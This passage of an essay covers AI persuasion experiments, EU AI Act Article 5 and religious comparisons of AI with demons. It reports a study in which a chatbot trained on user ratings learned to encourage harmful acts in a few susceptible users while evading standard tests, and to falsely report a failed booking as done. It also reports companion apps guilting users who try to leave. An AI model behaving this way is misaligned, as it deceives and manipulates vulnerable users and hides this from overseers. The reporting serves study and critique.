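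The AI's main advantage was that it could say more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

This suggests that AI does not find better arguments than a champion debater, though it can deliver many more. Speed is still an advantage in a typed conversation. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start a reply while waiting for their partner's message, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might narrow the gap.

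People were also poor at noticing false claims. Those whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that partner had made things up. The number of claims seemed to matter more here than their accuracy. If so, a persuader who can make claims quickly loses little persuasiveness by being careless about the facts.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group. The experiment does not show whether AI could obtain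 a large gift or a monthly payment.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The earlier study of 19 models had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

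### How far the verdict has changed

Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI persuaded about as well as ordinary people. It now persuades better than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations with strangers, so it is superhuman at that task when compared with those groups. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. A friend or a family doctor might also do better, because people already trust them.

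In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) uses a broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society takes for granted. He distinguishes the typical professional from the best people in each field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk, and places superhuman persuasion above both. A champion debater may be ordinary at making friends or selling a house. Linch concludes that AI persuades better than professionals in the laboratory, but probably not outside it.

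Tadepalli goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. He argues that AIs can out-debate people but cannot make them listen. Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. If only one voter in a hundred would finish such a conversation unpaid, a 13-point effect on those who did would shift voters by only 0.13 points on average.

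Altman also predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The experiments can't show whether he was right about the order, because they measure only persuasion. AI has overtaken people at other tasks too, and Chen and colleagues describe the latest models as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

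In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people, and the models mostly did so by giving reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes this from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. A chatbot can learn to manipulate people even if nobody tells it to.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen. Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers simulated this with another language model playing the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

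In one test, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Some gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. The chatbot had given sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and went on giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background information left out that the users were gullible, so it could pick them out by other differences.

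A company could easily miss such behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing the problem. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases but not others. In one test, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. After the filtering, it tried to talk them out of making the booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

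Real users might rate chatbots differently than simulated users do. The researchers reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of users rewarded harmful advice. That is plausible, but they have shown only that a chatbot can learn to target such people. They haven't shown how often commercial chatbots do so.

Chatbots on companion apps, which act as friends or partners, sometimes use a simpler kind of manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines 1,200 real farewells to the most popular of these apps. The chatbots answered 37% of the farewells with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting that he would miss something. In further experiments, such replies kept people talking after they had meant to stop. A chatbot needs no psychological profile to do this, because the user has just said he is leaving.

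### Whether it helps to know the person

Companies can infer a good deal about people from behavioural data, but newer experiments have had mixed results on how much this helps persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which about 1,300 Americans read six social media posts asking for donations, then divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote others. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, some suited a very different person, and some were general.

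The model's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments. Personalization helped in one experiment, and in the other, posts meant for a different kind of person did worse. A persuader who relies on a mistaken profile may therefore do worse than one with no profile.

Over several days, repeated use may matter more than personalization. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third's had only the current conversation. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it.

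Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Someone who confides in a chatbot gives it more information that it could later use to persuade him. But Akbulut and colleagues studied advice, and did not instruct their chatbots to change anyone's mind about a particular question.

In a very small study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The chatbot received these measurements in two of the conversations, but participants did not know during the first two that it might.

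When people did not know about the sensors, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position 53% of the time with the measurements and 26% without. After the researchers told them about the sensors, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33. People may have become suspicious, or they may have been tired, since these conversations always came last.

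It is hard to say how much the pulse itself contributed. The chatbot that received the measurements also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the other chatbot had neither the measurements nor the instructions. The chatbot with the measurements also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give one chatbot the same instructions with no measurements, or with someone else's. Wei and colleagues did something like this in a preliminary test of how the chatbot wrote, but not when they measured persuasion.

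In the largest experiment, extra information about people made little difference to political persuasion. The small study leaves open whether a chatbot could persuade people much better by following their reactions as they happen.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that work below a person's awareness and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. These are illegal only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

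The article separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the AI materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

These conditions exclude much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about the minimum wage by listing facts would probably not break the law. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty about leaving may be manipulating him, but a few more minutes of conversation would hardly count as significant harm. If the app kept a lonely teenager awake every night, the case against it would be much stronger.

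The ban would more plausibly cover the chatbot that encouraged dependent users to take drugs. Article 5 does not list gullibility as a vulnerability, so a regulator might have to rely on the rule against manipulative techniques. The company could answer that it never meant the chatbot to manipulate anyone. That defense might fail because the rule covers a technique's effects as well as its objective, although the word "purposefully" in the rule leaves some room for argument.

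A regulator would also have to show that people decided differently because of the AI. The rule covers groups as well as individuals, and experiments can show this for a group. In the donation experiment, AI clearly raised the average gift, but nobody can tell which donors would otherwise have kept their money.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not from text alone. An employer may not use cameras to check which staff look angry. The ban would not stop a shop from reading a customer's mood through a headset, though the rule on manipulation might apply if the shop used what it learned to cause him serious harm.

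These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

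## Religious writers on demons and AI, and how far the comparison holds

Religious writers who connect AI with demons make different claims. Some think demons use AI to reach people. Others think AI is itself a demon, or that a demon possesses it. A few argue only that AI resembles a demon in how it learns about people and influences them. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the other two. A demon might use a chatbot as it might use a pack of cards, without the chatbot being evil. Software could also influence people much as Aquinas's demons do even if demons did not exist.

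### Whether demons use AI

The boldest claim comes from Bob Larson, an American exorcist, who told the Daily Mail that talking with AI had led to a new kind of possession, according to a Russian news report, Lenta.ru's *Известный экзорцист рассказал о новом виде одержимости демонами* (2026). Luis Ramirez Almanza, a priest who organised a course on exorcism in Rome, is more cautious. *Exorcists Are Concerned People Are Using AI for Devil Worship* (Fike, 2026) reports that he wanted clergy to think about AI as a possible tool in spiritual warfare, the struggle against demons. People who used AI to worship the devil would be misusing it themselves, whether or not a demon helped them.

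In *The Artificial Intelligence Demon*, Driscoll (2026), a priest writing for the website Catholic Answers, accepts that a demon could use AI to lead someone astray, since demons can move physical things. He sees no more reason to fear this than to fear demons taking control of electricity or the human voice. He says that harm only a demon could explain is extremely rare because God and the good angels hold demons back, and that a new invention is no reason to expect this protection to weaken.

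Kosloski (2025), in *Could AI become possessed by a demon?*, also thinks that demons can influence material objects, including cursed ones. He says nobody can be sure whether the computers that run AI are cursed, but it seems unlikely because there are so many of them.

On Aquinas's account, a demon could interfere with a computer, because computers work by moving electric charge and demons can move things from place to place. But a demon would seem to have little reason to do so, since it could already make the man at supper picture his neighbour's sneer without one. A chatbot would let it put an argument into words, but Aquinas thought demons could already use outward signs, as human teachers do.

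The claim is also hard to test. A user may see evidence of a demon when a chatbot says it is a spirit, but Kosloski points out that AI could produce such a reply by itself, because it learns from the internet, where people have written a great deal about spirits. Kramer's theory of bewitched lovers had a similar weakness. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT*, an essay about users who believed that ChatGPT had put them in touch with other beings, concedes that nobody can say in any given case whether a demon is behind the AI.

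### Whether AI is demonic

Kosloski reports that some people on the internet call AI the antichrist or Satan, but he does not name any of them. He replies that demons can possess only human beings, and quotes the writer Peter Kreeft, who considered whether demons could possess cats or computers and answered that they want human souls. Kreeft's answer explains why a demon would not want to possess a computer, but not why it couldn't. Whether it could may matter little on Aquinas's account, in which a demon possesses a man by stopping his reason from working. If a computer lacks the power of reason, the demon could only move its parts.

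Driscoll argues that AI is a physical process, like electricity, and therefore not demonic in itself. He detests AI, but suggests that detesting something is no reason to think demons are involved in it.

The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan gives a fuller argument in an essay about an undergraduate seminar he taught in 2024, in which students read Aquinas on angels and then some classic papers about AI. He first posted the essay on his own site, and Public Discourse (2024) reprinted it. He looks for a standard of intelligence that does not simply favour creatures like us, and thinks angels provide one because they have minds without bodies.

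In Jagannathan's reading of Aquinas, a mind is free of material limits in two ways. Its intellect can grasp what a horse is, for example, rather than just register particular horses, and its will can set its own purposes. He thinks language models do neither. They recombine what people have written, so their output is no more their own speech than an echo in a cave is the speech of the rocks.

If he is right, AI is almost the opposite of a demon, since a demon has an intellect and a will but no body, while AI has hardware but no intellect or will. Not everyone will accept his argument about the intellect, because it assumes that a system trained on human writing does not aim to grasp the world people were writing about. But even if AI understands things, it is not a demon in Aquinas's sense, because it depends on matter and is not an angel that turned against God.

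The essay also compares AI to angels. Aquinas thought that angels do not really speak to human beings, because speech requires a living body. When Gabriel told Mary not to be afraid, he produced sounds that resembled speech. Jagannathan thinks chatbots imitate human language in a similar way. An important difference is that Gabriel understood his message.

A thing can also lead people into sin without being evil itself. In *AI May Encourage Sin*, Reilly rejects the "darker hyperbole" about AI and says that only human beings can be morally responsible. But he thinks AI encourages *acedia*, which Evagrius listed among the tempting thoughts and Aquinas defined as sorrow about a spiritual good. He argues that people who treat chatbots as persons may come to think that intelligence is only calculation and prediction, and may lose hope when they cannot compete with machines at either.

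### What the Vatican says about chatbots

*Antiqua et Nova*, the main Vatican document on AI, compares AI with idols rather than demons. Two Vatican departments issued it in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. It warns that people may turn to AI as a being greater than themselves, and that AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but did not speak. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since human beings made it.

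The Vatican worries about manipulation mainly because a few powerful companies control most AI and could use it to influence public opinion and manipulate people's consciences for their own benefit. On intimacy, it says that AI can imitate empathy but not feel it, because empathy involves grasping what another person is living through, including what their silences mean. It also says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud people is a grave wrong.

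In its discussion of privacy, the Vatican says that personal data can touch on a person's inner life and perhaps even conscience. It adds that AI can use a small amount of information to infer patterns in how people think. Aquinas said something similar about demons, but the Vatican does not mention this.

Pope Leo XIV has said more about emotional influence. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), his message for a Church day devoted to communications, he says that chatbots are surprisingly good at covert persuasion through constantly optimized, personalized interaction. He says they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states" because they are too affectionate and always available. He also worries that people will replace their friends with systems that record their thoughts and reflect their own views back to them. The experiments on political persuasion support his claim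 that chatbots are persuasive, but personalization added very little to the effect.

Leo returned to the subject in a May 2026 address, *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"*, where he spoke of the damage chatbots do when they exploit people's need for relationships. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026). He does not compare AI with demons in the January message or the May address.

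### Whether AI resembles a demon

First Things makes the comparison most directly. It draws on Augustine's account of diviners, who looked for messages in the flight of birds or the entrails of animals. These signs meant nothing, but the diviners' vices inclined them to see meaning there, and demons noticed the mistake and encouraged it. Similarly, a chatbot predicts what its user expects to read, and the user takes the reply for wisdom. Demons study people's weaknesses and offer them signs to match, and First Things describes the algorithm as doing something "nearly identical".

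The example of the diviners fits chatbots only partly. The birds' flight did not respond to the diviner, so demons had to adapt the deception to him. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, so the chatbot both supplies the sign, as the birds did, and adapts it to the person, as the demons did.

Jagannathan wrote a second essay, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), after readers asked why he had said so little about demons. He does not find constant warfare with demons plausible, but he thinks the old accounts show how vulnerable human thinking is, because it depends on the senses and the imagination. If a demon makes a man see something that is not there, the man's response is his own act because he chose it, but not quite his own because the demon deceived him. Jagannathan thinks people lose control of their thinking in a similar way when phones,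 search engines and chatbots come between them and the world.

Temptation seems a better comparison for AI than possession. According to Aquinas, a possessed man whose reason has stopped working is not responsible for what he does. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot can still reason, so the student is responsible for cheating.

### What people tell chatbots

Neither a demon nor a chatbot can read thoughts directly, but a demon would start out knowing far more about the person. A chatbot has only its training, the conversation and any records its company gives it, though people often tell chatbots what they are thinking.

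If, as Aquinas argues, a thought is hidden because it depends on the thinker's will, the thinker can reveal it whenever he wants. A demon watching the man at supper could only guess which thought had made him ashamed. Suppose the man then goes home and asks a chatbot how to apologise to a neighbour he stole from. He has now told the chatbot what the demon had to guess, and the company may keep a record of it. He chose to reveal the thought, and nobody read his mind or forced his will.

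This does not give the chatbot certain knowledge, because people lie to chatbots and can be wrong about themselves. The man may say that he is ashamed of the theft when he is ashamed that people found out. People have also long told their secrets to friends and confessors. But a priest must keep a confession secret, whereas a company may have commercial reasons to use what people tell its chatbot.

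The man also chooses what to type but not what software infers from it. A company might infer from a month of his questions that he is lonely and short of money, though he never said so. Leo XIV asks developers to be open about how they design their systems, so that users can give informed consent. To give it, the man would have to know what the company might infer as well as what it stores.

A chatbot's manner can also make people more likely to confide in it. Driscoll worries that people will believe AI knows and cares about them, much as a child believes a doll is a friend. Someone who believes this may tell a chatbot things he would never tell a company. He is still free to keep quiet, but he sees less reason to.

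Disclosure makes a large difference to the comparison. A chatbot has much less information about the man than a demon would, but he may have told it his private thoughts, which Aquinas believed a demon could not see.

### Signs and experience

When people do not say what they are thinking, both demons and software must infer it. A demon can examine a man's pulse, while a chatbot usually has only his words. A demon also understands why a sign goes with a passion, which a statistical model may not. That understanding matters little for everyday predictions, but more when circumstances change.

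A wrong inference also has different consequences in the two cases. If the hot-tempered man has silently forgiven his neighbour, a demon and a statistical model would probably both expect a fight. The demon would waste a temptation, but if a bank or an employer relies on the model, the man may lose a loan or a job. The Vatican objects to scoring people this way because their past behaviour should not deny them the chance to change.

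Demons have watched human beings for thousands of years, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A demon would have seen much that nobody wrote down. But unlike Cassian's thieves, a company can compare millions of people at once. It can give half its users one kind of reply and half another, and see which group talks for longer.

When a company tests an AI's replies on many users, it learns what works on average, not what will work on a particular person. The average may be enough for the company. If a new kind of reply keeps an extra 1% of ten million users talking, that is 100,000 people. Uncertainty about individuals gives a person some protection from a demon, which wants his particular soul, but it gives the public much less protection from a company that only needs to influence enough people.

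### Means of influence

Aquinas's devil can persuade people or offer them something desirable, and so can a chatbot. Neither can compel the will. But a demon can also act on a person's imagination and passions from inside the body, whereas a chatbot's words can reach a person only through the eyes or ears.

The man can therefore close his laptop, which is a better defence than any he has against a demon. He may keep thinking about what he read, and companion apps sometimes pressure users who try to leave, but no new message can reach him until he looks at a screen again. First Things advises people to treat AI as a tool with no special claim on their trust and to guard their attention as the monks did, which is easier with a chatbot than with a demon.

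On the other hand, a chatbot is always available. Aquinas thought that a demon probably has to leave a person alone for a while after losing to him, but a chatbot will flatter a man just as readily the day after he resists its flattery.

A demon can influence someone who does not know it is there, whereas people usually know when they are using a chatbot. But they may not know that its training has rewarded it for agreeing with them, which gives some support to Leo's description of chatbots as hidden influences. A warning about the training would help, but users would still have to remember it while the chatbot was agreeing with them.

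### Finding weak points without malice

Envy and pride lead Aquinas's demons to tempt people. Jagannathan says a language model has no purposes of its own, and the Vatican says AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people gave them. This looks like the greatest difference between AI and a demon, but AI may still be harmful.

Cassian's demons want to ruin a monk, so they try various suggestions and watch how he reacts to find his weak point. Training a chatbot on users' ratings, or on how long they keep talking, also favours whatever gets a strong reaction. People often react strongly where they are weak. A vain man, for example, enjoys praise, and an angry one likes to hear that he is right. Such training can therefore find the same weak points, even if nobody was looking for them.

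Suppose that thousands of angry men describe quarrels with their neighbours to a chatbot. Many of them stop writing when it suggests that the neighbour may have had a reason, but they write for another twenty minutes when it tells them that they have every right to be furious. If the company rewards the chatbot for long conversations, it will learn to take the angry man's side, even if nobody at the company wants him to hate his neighbour and the chatbot itself wants nothing.

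The experiments by Williams and colleagues support this argument, since their chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the few simulated users who rewarded it. Leo XIV similarly says that social media algorithms that maximise engagement reward quick emotions and penalise the slower effort to understand. But rewards do not always lead to harm, because people also give good ratings to advice that helps them. A company could also ask users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

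Malice still matters, because it affects what the tempter does next. A demon that wanted the man to sin would try to get him to his neighbour's door, whereas a system rewarded for his attention would do better if he stayed at home, angry and talking. A malicious tempter can also be patient, as Antony's demons were when they first won the monks' trust. Training that rewards each conversation separately gives a chatbot little reason to plan so far ahead.

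A company can also change what it rewards its software for, whereas nobody can change what a demon wants. Williams and colleagues, however, found that their two remedies did not reliably work. A swindler could also supply the malice that the software lacks by telling a chatbot to find lonely people and win their trust. The Vatican considers such deliberate misuse a more pressing danger than the theoretical risks of AI.

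Some experts fear that AI may come to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Jagannathan finds this interesting mainly as science fiction, but Pope Leo takes it more seriously. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that he told reporters concerns about AI going rogue are not "fake news". If the experts are right, AI could become more like a demon in its intentions. The argument about rewards does not depend on their being right, because it applies to systems with no aims of their own.

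### Who restrains demons and AI

Aquinas's demons have the power to do many things that God forbids, just as companies are able to do things with AI that the law forbids, such as the harmful manipulation covered by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. But Aquinas's God sees every temptation and can stop any of them, while regulators may not hear about a harmful chatbot until it has hurt people, and then they have to prove what it did. The Vatican points out that when a system learns for itself, it can be hard to reconstruct how it reached a result or to decide who is responsible.

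Driscoll appeals to God's providence to reassure readers who fear that demons will exploit AI. This is a reasonable answer for a believer, but it does not show that companies will behave well, since God evidently allows people to do each other a great deal of harm. Kosloski also reassures readers that God is in control of this moment in history.

Leo thinks people must act as well. Winfield reports that he called for strong regulation and slower development of AI in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, he asks those who run online platforms not to be guided by profit alone, and asks legislators to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Perhaps the most useful difference between AI and demons is that people can inspect AI, fine the companies behind it and switch it off. They can do none of this to a demon,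 though they can pray for protection from it.

### Whether talk of demons excuses companies

Comparing AI with demons may distract people from the companies that build it. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, somebody chose what to reward during its training and somebody decided to release it. Calling the chatbot demonic makes the harm sound like the work of an alien power nobody could have controlled. Kramer's theory similarly shifted blame from an unfaithful husband to a witch.

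Jagannathan makes this kind of objection to people who attribute apocalyptic power to software. He wants a clear view of AI partly so that its makers will have to answer for the harm it does. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of human beings to transfer their responsibility to a machine, and blaming a demon would move that responsibility even further from them.

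The objection is strong against anyone who explains a chatbot's behaviour by saying it is a demon or is controlled by one, but weaker against someone who says only that AI and demons influence people in similar ways. That comparison does not imply that nobody is responsible, because in Aquinas temptation never excuses a person whose reason is still working. It can even help us see what a company should answer for. If demons succeed by learning people's weaknesses and tempting them accordingly, we can ask what a company records about its users, what it rewards its chatbot for, and whether it makes leaving difficult.

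On this view, the company resembles the tempter more than the chatbot does, since it has purposes and benefits when the user stays. The likeness is imperfect because most companies presumably want money rather than their users' ruin, so they are more likely to be guilty of negligence than malice. The Vatican also holds people who use AI responsible for the power they delegate to it, so a man who attacks his neighbour on a chatbot's advice can't put all the blame on the company.

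Readers may remember the word "demonic" and forget these qualifications. First Things ends by saying that the only real threat is our willingness to believe that AI is our friend or our superior, and it places no responsibility on the companies that design chatbots to seem friendly. But a writer can compare AI with demons and still hold companies responsible. In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan says one might call AI demonic "in a poetical mood" and, in the same passage, accuses the industry of a spectacular money-grab.
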